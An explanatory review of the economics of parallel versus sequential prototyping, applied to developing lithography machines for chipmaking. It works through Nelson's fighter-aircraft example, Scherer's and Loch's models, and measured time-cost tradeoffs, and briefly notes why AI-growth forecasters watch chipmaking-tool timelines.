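# Parallel prototyping as a way to buy time in developing chipmaking tools

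## What it means to buy time with parallel prototypes

Parallel prototyping means building several designs of the same machine at the same time, testing them all, and keeping the best one or combining the good parts of several. The usual alternative is to build one prototype, find its faults, and build the next. Economists have studied the choice between these approaches since the late 1950s, when the US Air Force wanted large technical advances and could not tell beforehand which designs would deliver them. The machines covered here are lithography systems, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers and are needed to make advanced chips.

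Suppose a new chipmaking tool normally takes six rounds of designing, building and testing a prototype and learning from the result. If each round lasts a year, development takes six years. A developer with plenty of money wants the tool in two or three. Whether money can replace the missing rounds depends on what the developer spends it on and what those rounds were for.

### Four ways to spend money on speed

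Development projects usually have a time-cost tradeoff, in which an earlier expected completion date costs more. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) describes three ways of spending more to finish sooner, which he and M. J. Peck set out in a 1962 book on weapons programmes. The simplest is to add talented people to a single design, though each addition helps less than the one before.

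Another is overlap, which engineers also call concurrency. It means starting a later step before the earlier one has finished. A company might build the factory while the prototype is still in testing. Because the later step starts without some of the information the earlier one would have supplied, the company may have to redo part of the work.

The developer can also pay for more branches, which are different designs or technical approaches pursued at the same time towards the same goal. The reason Peck and Scherer gave for funding several was that at least one should "hit the mark at the earliest possible moment".

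A fourth expense is building more copies of a single prototype. Copies let more people find faults in the same idea at once and let customers start their own preparations early, but they don't test a different idea. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017) give an example from chipmaking in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*. Ten light sources of one early type, which count as a single branch of prototyping, ran for more than five years, and five of the systems went to chipmakers. The sources were far too weak for mass production, but chipmakers could begin developing their manufacturing processes roughly five to seven years before production machines existed.

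From here on, parallel prototyping means paying for more branches. The other three kinds of spending still come up because hurried programmes tend to use all four together, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one saved the time.

### When branches can stand in for rounds

A developer using a series strategy runs one branch per round, or a few, and chooses the next based on the last result, while a developer using a parallel strategy runs several branches in the same round. According to *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, the parallel branches continue side by side until a clear choice is possible, which could be after one test or several years.

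Serial and parallel testing differ more in how they use information than in timing. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, call tests serial when the results of one test inform the design of the next, and parallel when the developer fixes the plan in advance and sticks to it. Real projects mix the two. An engineer might test a planned batch of designs, study the whole batch, and then build one or two more to check the conclusion.

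Developers who test all their prototypes in parallel can't learn from one test before the next, so they will build some prototypes that earlier results would have ruled out. But as Loch and colleagues point out, a developer who tests every alternative together finishes after one round. This relies on the large assumption that the right design is already among the alternatives.

Suppose each prototype has a one-in-six chance of working, whatever happened to the earlier ones. A developer who builds one per round then needs six rounds on average. With N prototypes per round, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (5/6)^N, and the average number of rounds is 1 divided by that chance. Building three per round brings the average down to about 2.4 rounds, six to 1.5, and twelve to 1.1. The total cost rises more slowly than the number built per round. The developer builds about 7 prototypes on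 average with three per round, 9 with six, and 13.5 with twelve, compared with 6 when building one at a time. On these assumptions, spending more on prototypes is a fairly effective way to reduce the number of rounds.

Suppose instead that each prototype exposes a fault that nobody could have seen until the previous fault was fixed. Six prototypes built in parallel in the first round are then six first guesses. The best of them may be a better starting point than a single guess would have been, but engineers will still need most of the six rounds, because they cannot fix a fault before it appears, however much they spend.

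A project's time floor is the shortest time it can take, however many branches its backers fund. The floor is one round in the lucky case above and close to six in the unlucky case. A round also has a minimum length, since people have to make the parts, assemble them and run the prototype. Most real machines presumably fall between the two cases, and it's usually hard to know where until the project is well under way.

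In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that the case for parallel work is clearest when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. New lithography machines clearly meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on which part of the machine is being prototyped.

### The parts of a lithography machine

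VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, compares lithography to developing a photograph. Light carries the circuit pattern from a master image, the mask, to a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, the photoresist. The chemicals change where the light lands, which leaves the pattern on the wafer. A factory repeats this dozens of times, layer by layer, to make a chip. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Its *Lithography principles* describes the machine as essentially a projection system, though it shrinks the image, unlike a cinema projector.

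The light source makes light of one wavelength. The optics, a series of lenses or mirrors, carry that light to the mask and then focus the pattern onto the wafer. The wafer stage holds the wafer and moves it so that the machine can print the same pattern in almost a hundred places. The mask (or reticle) also moves, sliding through a narrow slit of light while the wafer slides the opposite way. Because the pattern on the mask is larger than its image, the mask has to travel farther and faster. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives accelerations of 5 g for the wafer and 15 g for the mask, with sensors that check the wafer's position about 20,000 times a second to within 60 picometres, less than the width of a silicon atom. The last element is the medium the light crosses, which includes air, water or a near-vacuum, depending on the machine.

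The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature size the machine can print as k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can gather and focus, and k₁ is a factor that covers the rest of the printing process. A developer can therefore print finer patterns by shortening the wavelength, increasing the numerical aperture, or lowering k₁.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography uses laser light at 248 or 193 nanometres. The 248-nanometre lasers run on a gas mixture containing krypton and fluorine, and the 193-nanometre lasers use argon and fluorine. DUV machines focus the light with lenses.

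Immersion lithography is 193-nanometre lithography with a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, the water lets the numerical aperture exceed 1, and the best immersion machines reach 1.35. Dividing 193 by 1.35 gives about 143 nanometres, but good process control brings the smallest printed feature down to 38 nanometres, according to ASML's *Light & lasers*. To print anything finer, chipmakers print a single layer in several passes, which requires more masks and creates more chances for error.

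Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography reduces the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres. Dividing it by even a modest aperture of 0.33 gives about 41 nanometres instead of 143. But nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine needs a vacuum chamber and uses mirrors in place of lenses. Each mirror has more than a hundred thin layers and a surface smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. The light comes from a hot plasma, now usually tin. Developers spent years on two rival ways of heating it, with a laser (laser-produced plasma) or with an electric discharge (discharge-produced plasma). In ASML's machines, a laser hits 50,000 tin droplets a second, twice each.

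### From watts to wafers per hour

For much of EUV's history, the number people in the industry watched was power at intermediate focus, which is the usable EUV light, in watts, that the source delivers to the scanner (the rest of the machine). A curved mirror inside the source collects light from the plasma and sends it into the scanner through a small opening, the intermediate focus.

Power at intermediate focus is easy to mistake for the power that reaches the wafer. Hatcher (2012) confused the two in *Laser pre-pulse proves key to EUV ramp*, an error of a factor of several hundred. Each mirror reflects at best about 67% of the light, so ten reflections leave 0.67¹⁰, or about 2%, and other losses reduce it further. Fomenkov and colleagues estimated that 100 wafers an hour requires a little over half a watt on the wafer and more than 200 watts at intermediate focus. A 193-nanometre source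 supports 200 wafers an hour with 90 watts.

Power matters because the photoresist needs a fixed amount of energy per square centimetre, the dose, for the pattern to form, so the stage has to scan slowly when the light is weak. At 100 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 36 seconds. If the light is on for 60% of that time, exposure takes about 22 seconds and moving between positions takes the other 14. Doubling the power halves the exposure time but doesn't change the other 14 seconds, so output rises to about 143 wafers an hour, well short of 200. Even that requires the stage and the mask to move twice as fast during exposure. Laser Focus World's *OPTICS FOR SCANNING* states more generally that more power raises throughput until the stage sets the limit.

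ASML's current work follows this pattern. Heise's *EUV Lithography* (2026) describes a test source that raises the power from 600 to 1,000 watts by firing at twice as many droplets, with three laser pulses for each. ASML expects machines with this source to expose 330 wafers an hour by 2030, 50% more than existing models. But the scanner also has to change, to survive years of stronger light and to move the masks faster. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, concludes that source power will no longer limit throughput. That may change, since finer patterns are likely to need higher doses, as *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) explains, and a higher dose uses up the extra power.

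### Why the parts depend on each other

Changes in one part of the machine keep causing work in another. Light warms the optics and bends them by nanometres, which is enough to spoil a chip, so small motors have to push each element back into place. The exploding tin throws off debris that would ruin the collecting mirror. ASML protects the mirror with a flow of gas, although the chamber would ideally hold none because gas absorbs EUV light. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* describes a more recent case. For the newest machines, the optics maker Zeiss removed one of the four mirrors in the section that shapes the light before it reaches the mask. This saved light but changed the beam's path, so ASML had to rotate the whole source by about 28 degrees.

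Some of these effects appear only after assembly. In Control Design's *Taking Control to the Extreme*, an ASML engineer says his team removes every known disturbance to the wafer stage, then may find new ones as it puts the functions together, such as those from the wires and hoses that have to connect to the stage.

A developer can run ten branches of a droplet generator on ten test benches fairly cheaply. Building ten complete machines would be far more expensive, since a single EUV tool has 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, by VerWey's count. Loch and colleagues find that testing costs far less when a product divides into modules that engineers can test separately, but a lithography machine divides only partly. Bench tests can identify the best droplet generator but can't show how a hose will affect the stage. Some rounds therefore have to take place on the whole machine, where money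 can replace fewer of them because branches are expensive and faults tend to appear one after another.

### Why forecasters of AI growth care

How much AI can speed up its own development may depend on the supply of chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) separates three feedback loops, through better software, better chip technology and greater chip production, and gives chip production the longest delays because it requires new factories. Unless software improvements are enough on their own, the time it takes to develop new or better chipmaking tools may set the pace. The chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel expects ASML to be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030. KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters story of October 2026, reports that ASML's chief executive acknowledged that supply would fall short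 of demand in both 2027 and 2028. The company had planned to reach 110 EUV machines a year by 2028 and was looking at perhaps a dozen more, but the first phase of its new factory would not open before 2029. TSMC, its largest customer, had said in July that it did not expect equipment to hold back its expansion. The shortage is of machines that ASML already knows how to build, whereas a much better machine, or a rival's substitute, would require a new development project. For comparison, ASML's *EUV lithography systems* says EUV took more than two decades to develop, with over €6 billion of ASML's own research spending across 17 years.

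## Nelson's fighter aircraft: how many prototypes to build at once

In 1961 Nelson illustrated his case for parallel work with a numerical example, which Scherer restates. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs that look equally promising. Building and flying a prototype of each design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The test flights then show whether the design is good, which has a probability of 0.4, or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months.

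The Air Force can pay for several prototypes at once. If at least one design is good, it finishes a good one and drops the rest. If all of them are poor, it picks one anyway and pays for the long development.

### What each extra prototype buys

With n prototypes, the chance that every design is poor is 0.6^n. The Air Force always pays $10 million per prototype and $50 million for further development, plus another $50 million if every design is poor. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6^n.

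The expected time has the same form, 40 + 30 × 0.6^n months. Every programme spends 20 months on prototypes and at least 20 months finishing a design, and it needs another 30 months if every design is poor.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million for each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
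| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

The second prototype pays for itself. It costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million and 7.2 months on average. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted at a meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. In Nelson's example, this is true only of the second prototype. The third saves 4.3 months at a cost of about $650,000 per month saved, the fourth saves 2.6 months at $2.2 million each, and the fifth saves 1.6 months at $4.8 million each. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to finish a month earlier, so three prototypes are best.

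A richer developer would build more prototypes but wouldn't gain much time. Under the formula, development takes at least 40 months however many prototypes are built. A single prototype leads to an expected 58 months, so building more can save at most 18 months, and five already save almost 16. A tenth prototype would bring completion forward by less than four days, so it is worth building only if saving a month is worth more than about $80 million.

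The floor exists because even a good design has to go through two steps of 20 months each. The developer could finish sooner only by shortening or overlapping those steps. Adding branches does neither, and only improves the chance of avoiding the 30-month penalty for a poor design.

The example also depends on the prototypes being cheap. If each one cost $100 million, a second would be worth building only if each month saved were worth about $12 million or more.

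### Waiting for results before building more

One of Scherer's two objections to Nelson's analysis is that Nelson simply assumed the value of a month. A developer who finishes late loses the benefit the product would have brought in during the delay. Scherer therefore has the developer choose the completion date T that maximises the discounted benefits from T onwards minus C(T), the cost of finishing by that date. The more the product would earn each month, the more branches are worth running at once.

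His other objection is that Nelson never considered a series strategy, in which the Air Force builds one prototype at a time and finishes the first good design. If the first two are poor, it finishes the third whatever its quality. The expected cost is $80.4 million, less than any of Nelson's parallel options, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building three prototypes at once costs about $10 million more and finishes 19 months sooner, or roughly $540,000 for each month saved. An Air Force willing to pay $1 million for each month saved should still choose the parallel strategy.

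Building prototypes in parallel costs more than building them in series, and the gap widens with the number of designs. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, gives $84 million in series against $88 million in parallel for two designs, and $78.2 million against $96.5 million for four. If the Air Force kept building prototypes one at a time until it found a good design, it would spend $75 million and take 70 months on average.

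The developer can also mix the strategies, and based on Nelson's numbers, it should. Suppose the first round has produced only poor designs. Finishing one of them costs $100 million and takes 50 months. Building three new prototypes and continuing with the best is expected to cost $90.8 million and take 46.5 months, so starting again is cheaper and faster. A developer who builds two prototypes, and then three more only if both are poor, can expect to spend $84.7 million and 49.5 months, compared with $88 million and 50.8 months under Nelson's two-prototype plan.

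Scherer's later calculations suggest that a second round of trials is usually worthwhile and that further rounds add little. In one case, similar to early drug screening, each trial costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1% chance of success. A success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, discounted at 6%. For each number of rounds, Scherer looked for the most profitable number of trials.

| Rounds allowed | Most trials the developer would run | Chance of success | Expected time (years) |
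|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 |

Allowing a second round raises profit substantially, because an early success makes the later trials unnecessary. A third or fourth round raises it only slightly. The projects in the top row take only a year, but a third of them end it with nothing. A developer who needs the machine and can't walk away after a failed round should probably pay more attention to the chance of success than to the expected time.

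How the developer divides a fixed number of trials between rounds seems to matter less. In his 1966 paper, Scherer calculated that the cheapest way to spread 60 trials, each with a 5% chance of success, over six periods was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. This schedule holds back most of the spending in the hope of an early success, but it saved only 3.3% compared with running ten trials in every period. The number of trials per period affected profit strongly, above all in the early periods. Scherer advised choosing the best number for the current year and recalculating it the next year with the new results.

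### When the developer wants the best design

Nelson's fighters come in only two grades, so once the Air Force has a good design, another good one adds nothing. Many parts of a lithography machine, however, vary in quality by degrees. Light sources, for example, differ in power, and the developer wants the most powerful one that runs reliably. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) analyse research in which only the best result is worth anything. They argue that parallel projects still needn't be wasteful, because nobody knows beforehand which will be best, but that rivals tend to choose projects that are too similar.

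How far the best of n designs exceeds the average depends on how widely the designs vary. Suppose their performance follows a normal distribution and each design is independent of the others. If Φ(x) is the chance that one design falls below x, the chance that all n do is Φ(x)^n. The expected best is then the integral of x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) over all x, where φ is the bell curve. This is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for two designs, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so each tenfold increase in the number of prototypes adds less than the one before.

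Suppose that first attempts at a light source average 100 watts with a standard deviation of 20, that lessons from each round add 20 watts to the next round's designs, and that the target is 200 watts. A developer with one branch per round reaches the target in the sixth round. With ten branches per round, each round starting from the best design of the last, the expected best is 131 watts in the first round, 182 in the second and 233 in the third. With either a hundred or a thousand branches per round, reaching the target takes two rounds.

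This result favors parallel work much more than Nelson's does because it assumes that designs vary as widely in every round as they did in the first. Engineers who all start from the same winning design will probably produce increasingly similar designs. If the standard deviation halves each round, ten branches need four rounds and a hundred need three. There is also a physical limit to the share of EUV light a mirror can reflect, and once designs are close to that limit, building many more of them achieves little.

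Some kinds of research have the opposite pattern, with a few results worth far more than all the rest. Scherer studied this case in what he called a dartboard experiment. He made 40 boards of 100 squares and gave each square a payoff drawn from a lognormal distribution, which is heavily skewed. The average square paid $7,032, while the largest payoff on a board averaged $334,532. The developer throws darts at random, pays a fixed price per throw, and collects each square's payoff the first time a dart hits it. When throws cost $4,000 or less, average profit was highest at 100 throws, the most Scherer tried. At $6,000 a throw the best number was 50, and at $8,000 it was 20.

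These exact numbers are not very reliable. Random throws that cost $8,000 and pay $7,032 on average should lose money, yet Scherer's sets of 20 throws made an average profit of $80,650. He acknowledges that these sets were lucky, and says only that the best number is between 15 and 40 when a throw costs close to its average payoff. A rough check gives lower figures. After m throws, the next one has a 0.99^m chance of hitting a square that hasn't been hit yet, so it is worth about $7,032 × 0.99^m. This value covers a cost of $4,000 for about the first 56 throws and a cost of $6,000 for about the first 16.

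The general conclusion, that cheaper trials justify more of them, still holds after the correction. But the dartboard model fits a drug company better than a toolmaker. A drug company can sell every successful drug it finds, so the payoffs add up, whereas the developer of a lithography machine needs only one design for each part.

### What a failed test rules out

The analysis so far assumes that a failed prototype teaches the developer nothing about the others. Loch and colleagues allow for a simple kind of learning. In their model, exactly one of N designs is right, and testing a design shows for certain whether it is right. Each failure makes the remaining designs more likely to be right. Each test costs c, and each round of testing causes a delay that costs D.

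The developer should test the most likely designs first, in batches. The best number of batches is the largest whole number k for which k(k − 1) is less than 2Nc/D, with no more than one batch per design. If all the designs are equally likely, each batch should contain D/c fewer designs than the one before.

At Nelson's prices, a prototype costs $10 million and the delay of a 20-month round costs $20 million. With twelve equally likely designs, 2Nc/D is 12, so the developer should plan three batches. Since D/c is 2, the batches should contain six, four and two designs. On average, the developer builds 8.3 prototypes in 1.7 rounds. Testing all the designs at once would take twelve prototypes and one round, while testing them one by one would take an average of about 6.5 prototypes and 6.5 rounds.

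These batches shrink, whereas those in Scherer's 1966 paper grew from 6 trials to 17, because the two models treat delay differently. Scherer fixed the number of periods in advance and attached no cost to using all of them, so the developer saved money by postponing trials. Loch and colleagues include a cost for every round, which makes it worthwhile to run the largest batch first.

Under their model, the developer should test every design in parallel once a round of delay costs at least as much as testing them all. In the example, that threshold is $120 million a round, or $6 million a month. When a prototype costs many times more than a round of delay, the developer should build one at a time.

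Cheaper tests therefore favour larger batches. Drug companies used to make and test perhaps five to ten compounds per round, but moved to hundreds or thousands when new methods cut the cost of each. Faster tests, however, favour smaller batches, because less time is lost waiting for each result. Loch and colleagues call the extreme case "fast-sequential" testing and give the example of car makers, whose computer simulations reduced the wait for some results to almost nothing. If simulation makes tests cheaper and faster by the same factor, c/D doesn't change, and neither does the best number of batches.

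Real tests are also imperfect, since a prototype on a bench doesn't behave exactly as it would in the finished machine. In their 1999 working paper, Loch and colleagues concluded that imperfect tests made parallel strategies more attractive, because a developer learns less from each result and so gains less by waiting for it. In the version published in 2001, they concluded that imperfect tests make these strategies less attractive.

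The best-of-n calculation suggests one possible reason for this. If the test error is as large as the real variation between designs, the highest-scoring design is often not the best. The expected gain from choosing among ten then falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 1.09, so the developer gets about 70% of the benefit while still paying for all ten prototypes.

Testing parts separately can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose a machine has four parts, with ten candidate designs for each. If each part can pass or fail on its own, 40 tests cover all the designs. If a part works only with particular versions of the others, there are 10,000 combinations. Loch and colleagues repeat an illustration that the economist Herbert Simon took from W. Ross Ashby, in which a thief tries to open a safe that has ten dials with a hundred settings each. The thief needs about 500 tries on average if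 every dial clicks at the right setting, but about half of 100^10 without the clicks.

They add that a single requirement involving every part removes most of the advantage of testing parts separately. Lithography machines have such a requirement, since nearly every part affects whether the pattern is sharp and in the right place.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

In Loch and colleagues' model, all the candidate designs are listed before testing starts, and a failed test eliminates one of them. Engineers often learn something more useful from a failure, such as a problem they hadn't thought of, and then draw up a design that wasn't on the list.

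*Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) describes a project where this happened repeatedly. The American company Cleveland Cliffs and the German company Lurgi built the first plant to use a new process for making iron briquettes from ore with hot hydrogen under pressure. The process had worked in a laboratory prototype, and the companies had prepared detailed lists of risks. Construction began in 1997, and the first phase of the start-up, in February 1999, went very well. Then the engineers met one fault after another, each just downstream of the last. For every repair they had to cool the plant, remove the explosive hydrogen, make the change and heat everything up again, which took days. Most of these faults were not on the companies' lists, and few of the listed problems occurred. The plant was running successfully by March 2001.

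A parallel strategy probably wouldn't have saved much of those two years. A second plant with a different design might have had fewer faults, but its engineers would still have run into them one at a time, and the companies would have paid for two plants.

*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) compares two ways of handling such projects. Selectionism means pursuing independent branches in parallel. Trial-and-error learning means changing the design, and if necessary the goal, as new information arrives. Uncertainty is unforeseeable when the developer doesn't know which factors matter, which is worse than knowing the factors but not their values.

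The simulation models development as a search across a landscape, where each location is a possible design and its height is how well that design performs. The developer starts somewhere and moves uphill in small steps. When the parts of a design hardly affect each other, the landscape has one main hill, and a single search will find the top. When the parts interact strongly, there are many peaks, and a single search can easily end on a low one. Several searches from different starting points have a better chance of finding a high peak, so in projects without unforeseen factors, the best number of parallel trials rises with complexity.

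Sommer and Loch found that when there are unforeseen factors, the best number of parallel trials can fall as complexity rises. De Meyer and colleagues attribute this to interactions between the parts of a design. A factor the developer has missed does no harm to decisions about the others if the parts hardly interact, but it can make those decisions wrong too if everything interacts. Ten parallel trials that all leave out the same factor may then show very little about which design will work.

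Trial-and-error learning was the better strategy when there were unforeseen factors and the trials could not take place in a realistic user environment. In a realistic test, however, unforeseen factors affect the result even though nobody has identified them, so the developer can pick the design that works without knowing why the others failed.

Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009) provide some evidence from real companies in *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, a study of 58 startups in Shanghai. Ordinary risk planning was enough when both complexity and unforeseeable uncertainty were low. Trial and error had the most potential when unforeseeable uncertainty was high. When complexity was high as well, running several approaches in parallel did better, provided the company could delay its choice until it saw how each performed in the market. The study is only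 weak evidence about lithography, because the sample is small and a startup can test a product on customers far more cheaply than a toolmaker can test a machine. But it supports the simulation on the value of realistic tests.

### Where each strategy wins

A parallel strategy works best when the developer already has several plausible designs, prototypes cost little compared with delay, and tests reliably identify the best design. It also helps when developers can learn little from failure. *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (Pich, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) gives cases in which learning doesn't work. The results may be too costly to obtain or contain too little information, or each lesson may force such a large change that the project doesn't settle on a good design in a reasonable time. The developer may then do better to run several approaches at once and keep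 the best one.

Building prototypes one at a time is better when they are expensive, results come back quickly and each failure shows engineers what to change. If the faults are also unforeseen and the tests unrealistic, building more prototypes in parallel is a poor use of money even for a well-funded developer.

When parallel trials and repeated rounds of learning are both expensive, De Meyer and colleagues suggest planning thoroughly, leaving some room in the design for changes, and trying to get it right the first time. Their example is the Boeing 777, whose first flying prototype was later sold as a commercial aircraft. A complete lithography machine is probably closer to this case than to Nelson's fighter.

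Nelson favoured running parallel projects early in development, when they are cheapest, but De Meyer and colleagues think that a developer facing important unknowns may first need to learn enough about the problem for parallel trials to be informative. Nelson's advice works for his fighter because he assumes that a $10 million prototype shows reliably whether a design is good. Early lithography prototypes are often single parts on a test bench, and they can't show faults that appear only when the parts work together.

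The realistic test for such faults is to run a whole machine in a chip factory, printing wafers day after day. To choose between branches on that evidence, a developer has to keep funding all of them through this stage, when they cost the most.

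## Measured tradeoffs between time and cost in development projects

Nelson and Scherer derived their time-cost tradeoffs from assumed probabilities and prices. Real tradeoffs are harder to measure because, as Scherer noted in 1966, companies can seldom run the same project twice under controlled conditions. Economists have instead asked managers what a project would have cost at another pace, or compared projects that took different amounts of time. Managers' estimates generally imply that speed costs extra, while comparisons between companies and projects often show that the faster ones were also cheaper.

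The usual measure is an elasticity, which here means the percentage rise in cost for each 1% cut in development time. In Nelson's fighter example, going from three prototypes to five has an elasticity of about 1.4.

### Managers' estimates of the price of speed

The economist Edwin Mansfield led the early work. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) analysed tradeoff curves for 29 product innovations. They examined what affected the curves' elasticity and how much companies overlapped the stages of development. They also used managers' estimates to calculate how quickly each project should have gone to maximise expected profit.

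In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), David Teece measured the same tradeoff in 20 projects in which companies built plants abroad with American technology, and found that faster projects cost more. Each 1 percent cut in time raised costs by a larger percentage when nobody had used the technology commercially before, when the project was large, and when a larger company carried it out. A new lithography machine would probably meet all three conditions, so speeding one up may raise its cost by more than average.

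In *The time-cost tradeoff in Research and Development* (1989), Graves reviewed the research and reported that a 1% cut in time may raise cost by 1% to 2%. The theoretical work he reviewed also implied that each further cut costs more than the one before.

ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion developing EUV lithography. If it had cut that time by 30%, it would have finished about five years sooner. Assuming the elasticity e stays constant, the cost would have risen by a factor of 0.7^−e, which is 1.43 when e is 1 and 2.04 when e is 2. ASML would then have spent about €8.6 billion at the low estimate and €12.2 billion at the high one. This is only an illustration, since nobody appears to have published an elasticity for a lithography machine.

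The next table gives the cost of a project as a multiple of what it would have cost at the original pace.

| Cut in time | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.04 | 4.16 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |

The elasticity of 4 comes from software. QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* describes a rule that the company had used for nearly 20 years, in which effort varies inversely with the fourth power of the time allowed. QSM reports good results, but only over a range of about 30%. Someone who had cut a schedule to 60% of the planned time complained that the rule gave an unrealistic 7.7 times the effort. QSM agreed, because the new schedule was shorter than the minimum possible time for the project. The bottom row of the table, which would apply to a developer who wants a six-year tool in three years, may therefore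 describe projects that nobody could carry out at any price.

Managers' estimates are also not very reliable. *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations* (Mansfield, 1996) cites Mansfield's earlier data from a large prescription-drug company, where more than 80% of projects overran their initial cost and time estimates. He blamed both real uncertainty and the pressure on managers to sell their projects. The data were old, but the research executives he interviewed in the 1990s thought forecasting had not changed much, and many thought it had got worse. If managers misjudge the cost and time of the plan they follow, they are unlikely to estimate those of a faster, untried plan more accurately.

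A further problem is that a single elasticity covers every way of going faster, so it can't show what branches alone would cost.

### Projects that were both faster and cheaper

In the 1980s, Japanese companies seemed to develop products faster and more cheaply than American ones. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, checked this with data from 50 Japanese and 75 American firms in six industries. The Japanese firms estimated that American companies took 18% longer and spent 23% more, while the American firms estimated gaps of 6% and 10%. The two sides disagreed most about electrical equipment, where the Japanese firms put the difference in time at 42% and the American firms put it at 3%.

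Mansfield then compared 30 matched pairs of companies and found that the Japanese advantage was limited to innovations based on technology from outside the company. For these, Japanese firms needed about 25% less time and 50% less money than for innovations based on their own technology. American firms took almost as long and spent almost as much on both kinds. When companies worked from their own technology, there was no significant difference between the countries. *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation*, a related paper based on about 200 firms, reached the same conclusion. Skill at adapting outside technology evidently saves time and money, but these results show little about how much faster a company could develop something new by spending more. Mansfield also thought that overlap between stages might explain part of the Japanese advantage, though the comparison doesn't isolate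 its effect.

His cost figures bear more directly on what extra branches might cost. In another 50 matched pairs, prototypes and pilot plants accounted for 16% of the cost of a new product in Japan and 17% in the United States. A company that built three prototypes instead of one, with no other change, would therefore raise its total cost by about a third. Tooling and manufacturing equipment accounted for a larger share, at 44% in Japan and 23% in the United States. These are averages across industries such as chemicals, rubber and metals. The prototype share may well be higher for a lithography machine, since prototypes of the whole machine are so expensive.

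Researchers in business strategy call the extra cost of hurrying "time compression diseconomies". Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool introduced the term in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989). They gave the example of business students, who may not learn as much in one year as in two, even if every input except time is doubled. An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* traces the cost to how a company builds up its resources, which depends on how productive the process is, how long each cycle takes and how much the company can absorb at once.

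*Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated time-cost elasticities for 459 oil and gas investment projects around the world between 1997 and 2010. It found that finishing a project one month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on average, and that only 12% of the projects would have cost more at a faster pace.

The likely explanation is that most of these projects ran more slowly than the cheapest pace. Delay costs money too, since a company keeps paying staff, rent and interest. A badly run project can therefore save money by speeding up, and it faces a tradeoff between time and cost only once it has removed the waste. A developer in a great hurry would go well past that point, where there is little oil and gas data. Oil and gas plants also tend to use technology that already works, so their builders have less to learn from each round than developers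 of a new machine do.

*Speed and Tobin's Q* (Pacheco-De-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung, 2008), an earlier study of the same industry, estimated that investing one month, or about 5%, faster than the industry norm raised a company's market value by $214.3 million on average. This applied when the speed came from the company's own capabilities. A company without those capabilities might have to pay heavily for the same month, and the estimate does not cover that cost.

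More recent evidence suggests that hurrying can reduce how much people learn. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, studied fertility clinics in the United Kingdom. At the clinics that accumulated experience fastest, success rates rose more slowly with experience. The difference was larger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases, and smaller at those with someone employed to coordinate their specialists. If engineers learn in a similar way, testing ten prototypes in a year would teach them less than testing the same ten over several years. But the comparison is loose, and fast-growing clinics may have differed in other ways that affected their results.

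### How soon developers can tell which design is best

Running several branches costs much less if the developer can drop the weak ones early. The best early evidence on this comes from *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962), which draws mainly on about 50 case studies of military research and development. Burton Klein was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force.

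His best-known example covers six fighter aircraft. Four ended up with different engines from those planned, and three with different electronics. Engineers had to modify five of the airframes extensively, and three of the aircraft were essentially different aeroplanes by the end of development. Three ended up with quite different military roles. Only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role, and it mattered less than its backers had hoped because another fighter could already do the job about as well. In a wider group of 24 weapon systems, only three kept their first choice of engine.

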